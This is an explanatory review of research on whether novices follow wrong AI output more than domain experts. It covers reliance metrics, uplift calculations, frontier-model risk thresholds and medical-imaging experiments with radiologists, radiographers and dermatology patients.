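# Do novices overrely on AI output more than domain experts?

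## What is overreliance on AI, and why might expertise matter?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's output when that output is wrong. It has become an everyday hazard because people now ask chatbots all kinds of questions, and the large language models (LLMs) behind them tend to write equally fluent text whether or not the content is correct. Suppose a pharmacist and a software engineer looking after her father both ask a chatbot whether someone on warfarin, a blood thinner, can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot confidently tells both that the combination is safe at ordinary doses, when in fact taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The pharmacist knows this and rejects the answer, but the engineer has no particular reason to doubt it and gives her father the ibuprofen.

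The engineer is a novice here, meaning a person with little or no training in the domain of the task, even if they are skilled in other areas. The pharmacist is a domain expert, someone with training and practice in that domain. Cases like this don't show that novices overrely more than experts do, because the outcome could easily have been different. The engineer might have read the leaflet in the box, or the pharmacist might have been in a hurry. If the chatbot's reply had been correct but surprising, the pharmacist might have wrongly dismissed it.

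### Reliance, trust and automation bias

That last mistake, rejecting or ignoring AI output when it is right, is called underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, treats overreliance and underreliance as failures of a single ability. A person who relies on AI appropriately can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Telling them apart isn't enough, because someone can suspect that an answer is wrong and still follow it.

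Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they believe in a system, whereas reliance is whether they actually take its advice. The two often don't match. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system greatly merely because its output agrees with what they already think, and that they may have to rely on one they don't much trust. So a survey in which experts reported less trust in AI than novices did would be weak evidence about which group follows wrong answers more often.

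Even users' behaviour can be a misleading measure of their reliance. If a system is right nearly all the time, a user who accepts all its output will do well without judging any of it. Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other information, including one's own judgement. Like complacency, it is one cause of overreliance, but people can overrely without it. The engineer may have weighed the reply as carefully as she could and known nothing that contradicted it. A pharmacist who knew about the bleeding risk but gave way because the computer's answer sounded certain would be a much clearer case of automation bias. The remedies probably differ too, since a reminder to stop and think could help the pharmacist but would not give the engineer the fact she lacks.

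### Rejecting wrong output and accepting right output

Novices may rely on AI differently from experts in two ways. They may be worse at rejecting wrong output and better at accepting correct output. Both can be true at once, because a general tendency to accept AI output would produce both.

A novice can follow more of an AI's wrong answers than an expert does and still finish with more correct answers, as an invented example shows. Take 100 questions, each with one right answer, and an AI that gets 80 of them right. A novice follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. An expert follows 60 of the right answers and only 4 of the wrong ones. Because each question has only one right answer, anyone who rejects it ends up wrong. Suppose that after rejecting a wrong answer, the novice finds the right one a quarter of the time and the expert seven times in eight. The novice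 then finishes with 77 correct answers and the expert with 74.

If the AI is instead right on only 40 of the 100 questions and both people keep the same habits, the novice drops to 41 correct answers. The expert, who was already rejecting most of the wrong output, drops only to 72. Readily accepting AI output works well when the model is good but leads to many errors when it is poor, so it is hard to say who relies on AI "better" without knowing how often the AI is wrong on the task at hand.

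Little evidence directly compares novices with domain experts. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Participants were novices in 20 of them and "Domain/AI Users" in the other two, a category that includes both people who know the subject and people who know the technology.

### What kind of expertise?

Knowing a subject is different from being skilled with AI, which means knowing how to phrase a request, when to start a new conversation, or which tools to attach to the model. A software engineer may be very skilled with AI and still know nothing about blood thinners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the AI developer's tests of that model, describes an exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with dedicated LLM experts to plan a defence against a crop disease. Such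 a pairing makes sense only if one person often lacks one of the two skills.

The same exercise shows that domain expertise comes in degrees. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease, while three had general microbiologists. For this task, a general microbiologist is an adjacent expert, someone trained who works in a neighbouring field. Adjacent experts complicate comparisons of novices and experts because they know a good deal that a novice doesn't, yet may lack the specific knowledge needed to recognise a wrong answer.

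Believing you are an expert is different from being one. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 members of the American public to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before planning each event, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They could then request a plan written by GPT-4. Those who requested one tended to be less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI.

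The researchers had also removed a key planning step from each AI plan. Participants who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the AI's text thoroughly and missed important information, even though they had been warned that such systems make mistakes and offered a cash bonus for the most complete plan. In a second study, with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who would see the advice. Seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

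The participants were members of the public planning ordinary events, so the results bear on confidence, not real expertise. Still, they suggest that using AI may make novices feel more expert without making them better at spotting what is missing. If so, an experiment that sorts people by self-rated expertise may be measuring something quite different from training.

### Why an expert might catch an error, or miss one

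The simplest advantage of expertise is having an answer in mind before reading the AI's. The pharmacist already knew about warfarin and ibuprofen, so the reply conflicted with what they knew. The engineer had no such knowledge, so little prompted them to check the reply.

When experts don't already know the answer, they can still check whether the output fits with the rest of what they know. Anthropic reports that testers of Claude Mythos 5.1 found order-of-magnitude scaling errors and figures that turned out to be guesses. A quantity ten times too large looks odd to someone who has handled such quantities for years, but not to anyone else. Other faults involve no false statement. The system card for the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). One example is citing research that is only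 superficially relevant, which a reader can notice only by knowing the research.

Expertise also helps users know what to ask next, which matters more with a chatbot than with older decision aids that gave only one recommendation. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model's first plans were optimistic and included reassurance about practical obstacles, but that the model readily revised a plan when a user challenged it. Users could therefore often get a better answer, but only if they knew there was something to object to. Some of Anthropic's own science fellows, who were testing the model for the first time, also had to rely on their subject knowledge to frame questions that would draw out useful information.

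Anthropic concludes that users who know how to challenge the model's recommendations catch errors more often, while other users carry the errors forward. This is close to saying that novices overrely more. But the conclusion is based on testers' feedback, without a count of how many errors each kind of user caught, so it should probably carry less weight than a controlled comparison. The fellows also found the model's criticism of their weak ideas useful, which suggests that a model that corrects its user can make up for some of what a novice doesn't know.

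On a rival view, expertise makes people worse at using AI because it makes them too sure of themselves. Colombatto and colleagues note in their summary of earlier research that people who feel confident in their own knowledge may be less inclined to seek or use AI advice, even when the system is demonstrably reliable. The same mechanism that protects the pharmacist is at work here. Experts who already have an answer in mind become suspicious when the AI disagrees, whether the AI is wrong or they are. A model that readily changes its answer when challenged could make this worse, because an expert who wrongly objects to a correct answer may get an incorrect one in return and take it as confirmation.

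Expertise probably both helps and hurts people's use of AI, and the balance depends on the task. Experts should do better than novices where they know more than the model, but where the model now outperforms them, their resistance to its output may cause more errors than it prevents.

### Uplift trials and risk thresholds

The difference between novices and experts affects estimates of how dangerous a model is. Uplift is how much better a person performs with access to AI than with the internet or other ordinary tools. To measure it, researchers run an uplift trial, in which they give one group an AI model and a comparable group only the ordinary tools, set both the same task and compare the results. The measured uplift depends on the choice of ordinary tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023,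 when AI models were much less capable.

Such a trial tests a person and a model together. This is an advantage over testing the model alone, because a user might ignore a correct answer or miss a wrong one that may ruin their work. It also means that the results depend on the kind of person who took part. We can't simply assume that results from biology graduates apply to people who have never worked in a laboratory, or vice versa.

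Some AI developers' safety policies define danger by the user's expertise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards label CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The policy's example of such a background is an undergraduate STEM degree. This group includes people with some training in biology as well as complete novices, such as an engineer who has never studied it.

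CB-2 concerns novel weapons and more capable users. In April 2026 it still covered significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models already met this description because they made such teams more productive in a general way. In May the company revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's changelog. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team can do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The team Anthropic has in mind might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes.

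Whether users can spot errors already affects these judgements. Anthropic says it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 partly because the model tends to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. A team without a specialist would lack the person most likely to notice them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a model that does cross the threshold.

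Anthropic does treat Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, while conceding that it is difficult to be fully confident, and applies the corresponding protections as a precaution. The users CB-1 describes seem to be the least able to catch the model's mistakes. If they carry those mistakes forward, an estimate based on the model's own test scores will overstate what they could do. But if they are also more willing than experts to accept correct output, an estimate based on how much experts gain could understate what they could do.

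## How can novices and experts be compared fairly?

A simple equation combines what a user gains from an AI model's right answers with what they lose from its wrong ones:

assisted accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Here p is the model's accuracy, a is the user's accuracy on questions the model gets right, and r is the user's accuracy on questions it gets wrong. Uplift is assisted accuracy minus h, the user's accuracy without the model. The equation follows from these definitions without any assumptions about how people think, so it holds for any task where each answer is either right or wrong.

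Suppose a novice and a domain expert have the following invented scores.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (h) | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy when the model is right (a) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy when the model is wrong (r) | 5% | 55% |
| Assisted accuracy with a model that is right 90% of the time | 81.5% (up 51.5 points) | 82% (up 12 points) |
| Assisted accuracy with a model that is right 40% of the time | 39% (up 9 points) | 67% (down 3 points) |

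The novice overrelies much more than the expert. When the model is wrong, the novice is nearly always wrong too, while the expert is still right more than half the time. But the novice gains more from both models, and with the better one is almost as accurate as the expert.

This happens because the novice has far more to gain. If the questions the model gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest, correct output raises the novice's accuracy from 30% to 90%, while wrong output lowers it from 30% to 5%. For the expert, correct output adds only 15 points, since they would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway, and wrong output subtracts 15. The expert therefore gains only if the model is right more than half the time, while the novice gains if it is right more than about 29% of the time.

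Real people probably wouldn't keep the same habits with both models. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people tended to overrely on highly skilled AI systems and underrely on less skilled ones. So values of a and r measured with one model may not apply to another. With a chatbot, even p can differ between two users of the same model, because an expert who asks a better question may get a better answer.

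### Novices and experts start from different answers

Comparing how often novices and experts follow wrong output is hard because they would have missed some of the questions anyway. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, and with its help a novice also gets 95 of them wrong and an expert 45. Without the model, the novice would have missed 70 of these questions and the expert 30, so the model's errors made the novice miss 25 more questions and the expert 15 more. On the 70 questions the novice would have missed anyway, following the model didn't change their score.

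Researchers disagree about whether to count those 70 as overreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used what they call the traditional view, which counts them, and another ten used a newer view that doesn't. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) treats people as overreliant when they follow AI advice that is worse than the answer they would have reached alone, so swapping their own answer for an equally bad one wouldn't count either.

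Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose a newer way to measure reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. People answer a question alone, then see the AI's advice and can revise their answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong. The method excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

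Cases where people and the AI agree can make up most of the data. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. The clinicians and the AI agreed up to 81% of the time, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied a lot between studies. A high rate of agreement may mean only that both were good at the task.

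Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also help explain where uplift comes from. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for assisted accuracy that uses the same ingredients. Rearranged to show uplift, it becomes:

uplift = p·(1 − h)·(relative AI reliance) − (1 − p)·h·(1 − relative self-reliance)

The part before the minus sign is the errors that correct advice fixes, and the part after it is the correct answers that wrong advice spoils. The formula assumes that users' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, that users keep a correct answer when the AI confirms it, and that they stay wrong when their first answer and the AI's are both wrong.

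A novice has a low h, so they have many errors to fix and few correct answers to lose. A novice and an expert who respond to advice in the same way would therefore gain different amounts from it. Suppose both corrected 60% of their errors after right advice and kept 60% of their correct answers after wrong advice. A model that is right 70% of the time would then add about 26 percentage points to the novice's accuracy and only 4 to the expert's.

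With the original figures, the novice's relative AI reliance is 86% and the expert's is 50%. Their relative self-reliance is 17% and 79%, respectively. The two people's scores come from different questions, so we can't conclude from them that the novice is better at accepting right advice and much worse at rejecting wrong advice, though that may be true. The novice's relative self-reliance depends only on the 30% of questions they got right alone, which are probably the easiest ones plus some lucky guesses. The expert's depends on a much larger set that includes harder questions. For relative AI reliance, the expert has the smaller set, because it includes only questions that they got wrong alone. These are probably harder, and perhaps include some on which the expert was confidently mistaken.

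Lucky guesses matter most when a question has only two options. Someone who knows nothing about the subject will be right half the time, and if the AI then disagrees, they have no reason to stick with their guess. Dropping a correct guess lowers their relative self-reliance but is little evidence of gullibility. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, unaided accuracy was only about 55%, so many of the correct initial answers may have been guesses.

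*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) instead measures how often people end up right after initially disagreeing with the AI. The paper describes this measure as more independent of people's initial accuracy, but initial accuracy still affects it. Leaving aside cases where both the person and the AI are wrong, the novice in the example would score 83% with the better model and the expert 56%, because nearly all of the novice's disagreements are with correct advice. With the poorer model, the novice would score 59% and the expert 72%. A fairer test might compare novices and experts only on questions where both started with the same answer and similar confidence, though this could leave few cases to study.

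### Following more often and judging better

People who accept more advice, whether right or wrong, raise their relative AI reliance but lower their relative self-reliance. Discrimination is the gap between how often people follow right output and how often they follow wrong output, and it widens with better judgement. In the example, the novice switches to the model's answer 86% of the time when doing so would fix an error and 83% of the time when it would create one, so the novice barely discriminates. The expert switches less often but more selectively, with corresponding rates of 50% and 21%.

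Some researchers use signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a person can tell signal from noise and how much evidence they need before saying there is a signal. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that AI systems designed to recommend an answer led people to require less evidence, even though overall accuracy was similar with a different design. People with domain expertise were affected too. Two groups may therefore reach the same assisted accuracy in quite different ways.

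The distinction also suggests a different reading of the hotel-review experiment. Among the 100 people who received plain advice, relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%, so participants switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was right (30%) as when it was wrong (28%). That looks more like a general reluctance to switch than good judgement. Another 99 people saw the same kind of advice with the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted. They switched 39% of the time after right advice and 31% after wrong advice, so the highlighting may have helped them a little to tell right advice from wrong.

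A more recent experiment found higher accuracy without better discrimination. For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Participants had advice from a multi-modal AI model, which used both photographs and technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. The group with the richest interface also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, along with written explanations. This group was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the verdict-only group.

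The extra accuracy came from following the model more often. People with the richest interface followed right advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those with the plainest. But they also followed wrong advice more often, overriding it only 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%. The gap between following right and wrong advice was therefore similar, at about 13 points with the richest interface and 12 with the plainest. In every group, average accuracy was below the 75% that participants would have reached by accepting all the advice.

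Part of the shift occurred because seeing the model's verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agree made people more likely to follow its advice. This agreement was uninformative, since Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the model was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed. On cars where the verdicts agreed, people overrode wrong advice 25% of the time when they saw both verdicts, compared with 37.5% when the interface hid them. Seeing the verdicts disagree made almost no difference.

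The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers. The experiment therefore can't show whether experts would have been harder to sway. Participants also saw the advice before giving any answer of their own, so there is no way to calculate their uplift.

Making people more cautious about AI does not necessarily help them judge when to rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a study of three interventions that each reduced overreliance in at least some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

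In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of failing to tell good advice from bad from the effect of following too much advice. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They estimated the best score anyone could have achieved by choosing between their own answer and the AI's on each question, and then the best score for someone who had to follow the AI exactly as often as participants did.

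The two scores were very close. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. If the same is true of novices more generally, getting them to accept less AI output would help little unless they also learned which output to reject.

### When is it a mistake to defer?

Suppose someone can't tell right output from wrong at all. They accept the model's answer on a share f of questions, regardless of who is more likely to be right, and keep their own answer on the rest. Their expected accuracy is f·p + (1 − f)·h, where p is the model's accuracy and h is their own. If p is greater than h, expected accuracy rises with f, so they do best to follow the model every time, but if p is less than h, they do best to ignore it. Schemmer and colleagues give the same rule for AI errors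 that have no detectable pattern.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove a related result for decisions with two options, where rejecting a recommendation means choosing the other one. For example, a user might be unable to tell when a model that is right 70% of the time is wrong. If they reject 30% of its recommendations, which feels like oversight, their expected accuracy is 58%, compared with 70% if they follow them all.

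Overreliance on single answers can therefore be part of a sensible policy. In the worked example, both people would have done better to accept everything from the model that is right 90% of the time, since the novice scored only 81.5% with it and the expert 82%. Accepting everything from the model that is right 40% of the time would still raise the novice's score from 30% to 40%, but it would be a serious mistake for the expert, whose score would fall from 70% to 40%. The expert could do better by accepting only some of the answers than by accepting all or none of them, if they were good enough at choosing which.

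Something similar seems to have happened in a real experiment, also on fake hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues reanalysed it and found that participants would have done better by always following the AI, whichever kind of explanation they were given. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI could do better together, because the AI was so much better than the people.

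The argument for deferring depends on users knowing how accurate the model is, all errors being equally serious, and users having no easy way to check an answer. Each of these assumptions is often false.

Novices may have a particularly poor idea of p. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. They learn how reliable the AI really is only by checking, while unchecked use gives them a noisier and more optimistic impression. Someone who always defers could therefore overestimate the AI for a long time. Average accuracy can also mislead novices, since a chatbot that is right about most medical questions may still be unreliable on drug interactions. People also need to compare the AI's accuracy with their own, which is difficult if seeing AI advice makes them more confident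 in themselves as well as in the AI, as Colombatto and colleagues found.

It is reasonable to assume that all mistakes are equally serious in a quiz, but not in medicine. The engineer who asks a chatbot about her father's drugs might get good advice nine times out of ten and still do him great harm on the tenth. Schoeffer and colleagues show how researchers can allow for this with a score that penalises following wrong output more heavily than rejecting right output. In long plans, too, one critical failure, an error that would by itself make the whole plan fail, can outweigh many correct steps.

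How much effort it takes to check AI output depends on expertise. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. Checking takes effort, and workers who find an error have to redo the task themselves. The paper shows that a very small difference in the ability to find errors can make the difference between checking the output and accepting it unchecked, even for a rational, unbiased worker. A novice who rarely finds errors may therefore be acting reasonably, but only from their own point of view, when they stop looking for them. An employer who loses more from mistakes than the worker does could end up worse off than before the AI arrived.

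Some checks, however, need little expertise. The engineer could have read the leaflet in the ibuprofen box. If that would have been enough to discover the danger, her decision to rely on the chatbot is hard to defend. Whether novices are wrong to defer may depend less on how much they know than on whether they have access to a reliable check.

### What to look for in a study

A study that compares novices with experts is much more informative if it has the following features:

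- Both groups do the same task, preferably with the same questions. Experiments on mammograms or photographs of skin disease can achieve this by showing everyone the same images. In chatbot studies, researchers also need to record what the model told each person.
- The researchers measure each group's unaided accuracy and report results separately for right and wrong output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) does this for 122 difficult items, of which the model got 46 right. One form of help that exposed people to the model's answers raised their accuracy well above the unaided level on those 46, but produced no meaningful gain on the other 76.
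- The model makes errors about as often as it would in ordinary use. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was right on only half of those that participants saw. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it also made following the AI a much worse policy than it would normally have been.
- The measure of expertise is defensible, which usually means training, professional experience or a test of knowledge in the domain of the task. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses "experts" for people who rate their own expertise highly, and makes clear that they need not have any credentials. Real experts also need a task that suits them. Raees and Papangelis found that 45% of the experiments in their review used tasks that weren't relevant to participants' expertise.

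## Do people with less medical training follow wrong AI advice more often?

People with less medical training probably do follow wrong AI advice more often, but the difference is less certain than the best-known results suggest, and very experienced doctors also follow a good deal of wrong advice. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that compare trainees with specialists on medical images. The one large study that includes people with no medical background, a study of skin disease, gave them a different task from the doctors.

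### Mammograms

*Automation bias in mammography* (2023) was long the standard reference. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw grades that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggested grade was right, accuracy was about 80%. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

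When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but such suggestions were still associated with a drop of roughly 35 points in their accuracy. Expertise did not make them immune to bad advice, even on the kind of image they read for a living.

It is harder to say how much expertise helped, because these figures compare scores with right and wrong suggestions and don't show how the radiologists would have scored without any. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have graded half of those 12 mammograms correctly on their own, and the very experienced ones three quarters. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered each group's score by about 30 points, and experience would have given no protection. If the two groups would have scored about the same on their own, nearly the whole gap between them would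 reflect the very experienced radiologists' better resistance to wrong suggestions.

### Brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, avoided this problem by having nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, once with the marks of a commercial AI detection program and once without. The readings were at least four weeks apart. The radiologists were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed. Three of the radiologists were trainees with a year or less of experience in brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain.

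On ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The radiologists rated each location from "certainly not" to "certainly" an aneurysm. The table shows how often they gave the wrongly marked places the lowest rating.

| | Without AI | With a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Qualified radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% |

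The three groups started almost level, so the difference is hard to explain by the trainees being worse at reading these scans. The trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 when they worked alone. The other two groups' recommendations hardly changed.

The qualified radiologists are adjacent experts, since they have full training in radiology but less in the brain. Their ratings shifted somewhat, but the change was not statistically significant. We would expect this order of the three groups if the expertise that helps is knowing what harmless vessels in the brain look like.

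The trainees also benefited from their readiness to follow the program. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The neuroradiologists had little room for improvement.

With only three people in each group, one unusually suggestible trainee could account for much of the result. Kim and colleagues counted 360 separate readings in their sample-size calculation, but readings by the same person aren't independent. They also showed everyone five correct detections beforehand to build trust, and told them to look at the program's marks before the scan itself. Both steps probably encouraged people to follow the program's advice.

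In practice, fewer scans would have false alarms than in the experiment, where half did, but a larger share of all alarms would be false. About 2% of people have an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues cite typical accuracy figures for such programs, which detect 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clear 83.5% of healthy people. At those rates, only about one alarm in ten would be real. A trainee who took most alarms seriously would send many healthy people for further scans.

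Some experts might also act on wrong AI output without believing it. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an alarm even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. An experiment with no patients or legal risk would not capture this.

The experiment also didn't test what happens when a program misses an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists assumed this would be rare and showed little concern about it, but they may have been too relaxed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes evidence that accuracy falls sharply when an AI misses a cancer. Rejecting a false alarm requires recognising that a marked spot is harmless, whereas catching an omission requires searching the rest of the scan as if the AI weren't there. Experts who are good at rejecting false alarms could still be careless about checking for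 omissions.

### X-rays of arms and hands

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant judged whether three sets of X-rays, drawn at random from 21, showed an abnormality such as a fracture. They then saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced an AI model, followed by the model's verdict and percentage confidence.

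The model was a real one that had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 sets, so the researchers didn't have to invent its mistakes. The table shows accuracy before and after participants saw the AI's output.

| | Students | Radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| Model right | 44.3% → 57.3% | 50.5% → 65.2% |

Wrong output lowered the students' scores by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. The radiographers also gained slightly more from right output, even though they had fewer errors to fix. On balance, the radiographers corrected about 30% of their errors when the model was right and lost about 6% of their correct answers when it was wrong, while the students corrected 23% and lost 16%. The radiographers seem to have been better at telling right output from wrong, and not just more reluctant to change their minds.

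The accuracy figures after a wrong AI verdict rest on only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The percentages are averages across sets of X-rays. Pooling all the decisions instead gives a much smaller gap, with students losing 6.4 points and radiographers 4.1. The "before" figures also count judgements of single images, while the "after" figures count judgements of whole sets, so part of each change may have nothing to do with the AI.

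The evidence that students changed their minds more often is firmer. They said the model's output had changed their diagnosis in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers, a statistically significant difference. Both groups' trust in the model fell during the study, from about 4 out of 5 to a little over 3. That may help explain why its errors did less damage here than the wrong suggestions did in the mammogram experiment.

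### Skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the paper under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here are from the 2025 version.

The members of the public worked through a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They then looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI model also gave a diagnosis for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly 10 of the 12 for every person.

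People saw the model's diagnosis and its confidence, either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by an LLM. In half of the design, they made their own diagnosis first, and in the other half they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start.

AI help raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by accepting every AI diagnosis. Nearly all of the improvement came from mistaking fewer harmless moles for melanoma. Their ability to spot actual melanomas barely changed.

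The gains and losses, in percentage points, depended on the kind of help:

| Kind of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The researchers conclude that LLM explanations amplify people's tendency to defer to AI. The data support this, though not overwhelmingly. Compared with the diagnosis alone, LLM explanations significantly widened the gap between people's performance with right advice and with wrong advice, but neither the extra gain from right advice nor the extra loss from wrong advice was significant by itself.

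People were right about 70% of the time alone, so they had more than twice as many correct answers to lose as errors to fix. The fact that the losses are larger than the gains therefore doesn't mean that they found wrong advice more convincing than right advice. Assuming they were equally good at both sets of photographs, those who read LLM explanations fixed about 44% of their errors when the AI was right and gave up about 30% of their correct answers when it was wrong. They didn't distinguish well between right and wrong advice, though they may have done so a little.

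LLM explanations also increased both the gains and the losses by roughly half compared with the plain diagnosis. With any of the four kinds of help, the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right about 61–63% of the time, assuming people's habits stayed the same. For a model well above that accuracy, the explanations that misled people most also helped them most overall. Whether the overall benefit justifies the added errors depends on how harmful they are, and a missed melanoma can be fatal.

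### Why the LLM explanations persuaded people

The LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4V, only explained the other model's diagnoses. The researchers gave it a photograph and the diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to be brief and list only criteria it was certain of. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have made its tone more confident. A chatbot free to disagree or express doubt might mislead people less.

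The explanations rarely contained made-up details. In one case, the AI had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the label by noting that the mole's two halves had different shapes. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and the mole was somewhat asymmetrical. A person would have to know how irregular a harmless mole can be to see the flaw in this argument, and a short tutorial is unlikely to teach that.

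Poor explanations also persuaded people. Three dermatologists rated the quality of each explanation. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people still gained about 11 points more from an LLM explanation than from a heat map, so the extra gain didn't come from the quality of the argument.

When the AI was wrong, LLM explanations also weakened the link between the confidence of members of the public and their accuracy. Zewe explains in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that people were more confident about their wrong answers when an LLM had helped them. Someone who is confident in a wrong answer about a suspicious mole is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

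### Did the doctors resist wrong advice?

The doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that doctors relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors. In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

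This is plausible, but the doctors had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of 34 skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Working alone, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time and listed it at all only 16.1% of the time.

The doctors' initial scores were so low that wrong AI advice could reduce them by only about 11 points, compared with around 70 for the members of the public. A doctor who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's equally wrong one would keep the same score and appear to have resisted the advice.

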